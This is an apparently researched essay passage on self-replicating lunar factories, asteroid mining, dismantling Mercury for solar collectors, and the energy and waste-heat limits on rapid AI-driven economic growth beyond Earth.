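In 1980 a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. Rockets would land a seed factory of about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up soil, separate its elements, make parts and assemble a second factory within a year. Under the design, the factory would produce 90–96% of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth, mainly light, hard-to-make items such as electronics, bearings and precision instruments.

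Even a small share of imported parts becomes a huge load if the factories keep doubling. If 4% of each factory came from Earth, adding 25 million tonnes of factories in a year would require landing a million tonnes of parts on the Moon, and two million the next year. Growth on the Moon would depend on launch capacity until robots could make nearly everything there, including chips.

Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). The first machines would be crude and depend heavily on parts from Earth. Each generation would make a larger share of the next, until the industry needed no imports. The team modeled a slow and a fast version over about 20 years.

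| Version | Landed from Earth (tonnes) | Industry after about 20 years (tonnes) | Average doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 | 156 | 5.4 |
| Fast | 41 | 40,000 | 2.0 |

The doubling times are approximate because the equipment would arrive in stages. Metzger and colleagues expect the industry to grow to millions of times US industrial capacity within another few decades. They describe their model as simple. It assumes that robots can learn to make every part, which is the hardest step. Advanced AI might make that assumption more reasonable than it was in 2013.

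The Moon is also short of some elements that industry needs. Its soil is rich in oxygen, silicon, aluminum and iron, but it has very little carbon or copper, and most of its hydrogen seems to be in ice near the poles. Engineers would have to use aluminum wiring and import or carefully recycle plastics. Solar-powered factories away from the poles would need enough energy storage to last a two-week night.

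Asteroids could supply some of what the Moon lacks. Some contain water and carbon, and others are mostly iron and nickel. A solid metal asteroid one kilometer across would weigh about 4 billion tonnes and might hold over 300 million tonnes of nickel, nearly as much as all known resources on land. It would hold only about half a million tonnes of copper, roughly a week of today's mine output. Asteroids, like seabed nodules, would therefore ease a nickel shortage much more than a copper shortage.

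Progress since these studies has been slow. NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Blue Origin, another rocket company, announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells on Earth from simulated lunar soil. Spacecraft have brought back about 5 grams of material from the asteroid Ryugu, 121 grams from the asteroid Bennu and just under 2 kg from the far side of the Moon. Nobody appears to have made metal from lunar soil on the Moon, let alone used it to build a machine that could make another machine.

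### Dismantling Mercury

Collecting a large share of the Sun's output would take so many solar collectors that builders would probably have to mine a planet for the material. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, proposed mining Mercury. They wanted to know whether a civilization could spread to other galaxies and needed an energy source for launching the probes.

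Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into electricity, and a tenth of that electricity lifts material off Mercury. Half the material becomes new solar collectors, which take five years to make and put in place and then provide power to lift more material. By Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, robots would finish dismantling the planet in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

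Energy hardly limits this plan at first. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to about 4 kg per square meter. At that weight, a collector could supply the energy to lift its own material in two or three days using only a tenth of its output. The assumed five years of manufacturing therefore determine how fast the plan can proceed. Starting from one square kilometer, covering the sphere takes about 55 doublings, so the plan implies a doubling roughly every seven months.

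Waste heat would probably cause more trouble than the plan allows for. Taking Mercury apart over four years would require about 14 billion TW. If 1% of that became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach more than 2,000°C to radiate it away, and the machinery would melt. At 400°C, the surface would take about 650 years to radiate the same heat, unless builders moved it to much larger radiators in space.

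Thinner collectors would make this far easier. A film weighing 100 grams per square meter, the same as Binder's plastic solar panel, would cover the sphere using only about 1% of Mercury's mass. Shedding the heat would then take about 14 years, by the same calculation. But nobody knows how to make such a light film that could steer itself and survive for years so close to the Sun.

### How many doublings lie beyond the Earth?

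The table compares the energy available in each place with the 19 TW of primary energy that people use now.

| Source | Power (TW) | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Moon | 13,000 | 9 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 13 |
| A billionth of the Sun's output | 380,000 | 14 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44 |

The Moon receives less sunlight than the Earth does, so lunar factories could support long-term growth only by building collectors in open space. The Sun's total output would allow about 31 more doublings than the sunlight reaching the Earth. The combined average power of all million Starmind satellites would have to double about 51 times to match that output.

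On the test path, energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in about 44 years. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that further growth would require other stars, and that the speed of light limits how fast anyone could reach them. The test path would need a second Sun's worth of power within a year, but the nearest Sun-like star is more than four light-years away, so yearly doubling would have to stop at about that point, whatever the technology.

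### Could it arrive in time?

Off-Earth industry would come too late to relieve the early copper shortage, which is likely to slow growth on the test path within two or three years. It would have slightly more time to help with heat, because waste heat on the test path takes 6.6 years to reach 2,000 TW, enough for about 3°C of eventual warming. To keep waste heat on Earth at that level while the economy doubled again, builders would have to put another 2,000 TW of machines off Earth within a year.

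At AI1's weight per kilowatt, those machines would weigh 28 billion tonnes, nearly as much as all the steel now in use. Furnaces and rolling mills would probably weigh more per kilowatt than computers. Launching 28 billion tonnes would take 140 million Starship flights, and their fuel alone would release an average of about 240 TW of heat. To reach that launch rate in time, the number of flights would have to double every four months from the day of full automation.

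Using lunar material would remove most of the launch problem, but factories on the Moon would start small and take a long time to catch up with industry on Earth. A 100-tonne seed factory that doubled every year would weigh only about 10,000 tonnes when the Earth reached 2,000 TW, and would take 28 years to match the weight of the steel now in use. Starting with a million tonnes would shorten this to about 15 years, but landing that much could take 100,000 Starship flights, including those needed to refuel each Moon-bound ship in orbit.

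If lunar factories doubled every month, a 100-tonne seed factory would grow to match the mass of steel in use on Earth in a little over two years. Binder's design for thin solar film suggests that energy supply might not rule out this rate, but the factories would also have to make chips, motors and machine tools from lunar soil just as quickly. Unless they can, space industry is more likely to restart growth after waste heat has slowed it on Earth than to prevent the slowdown.
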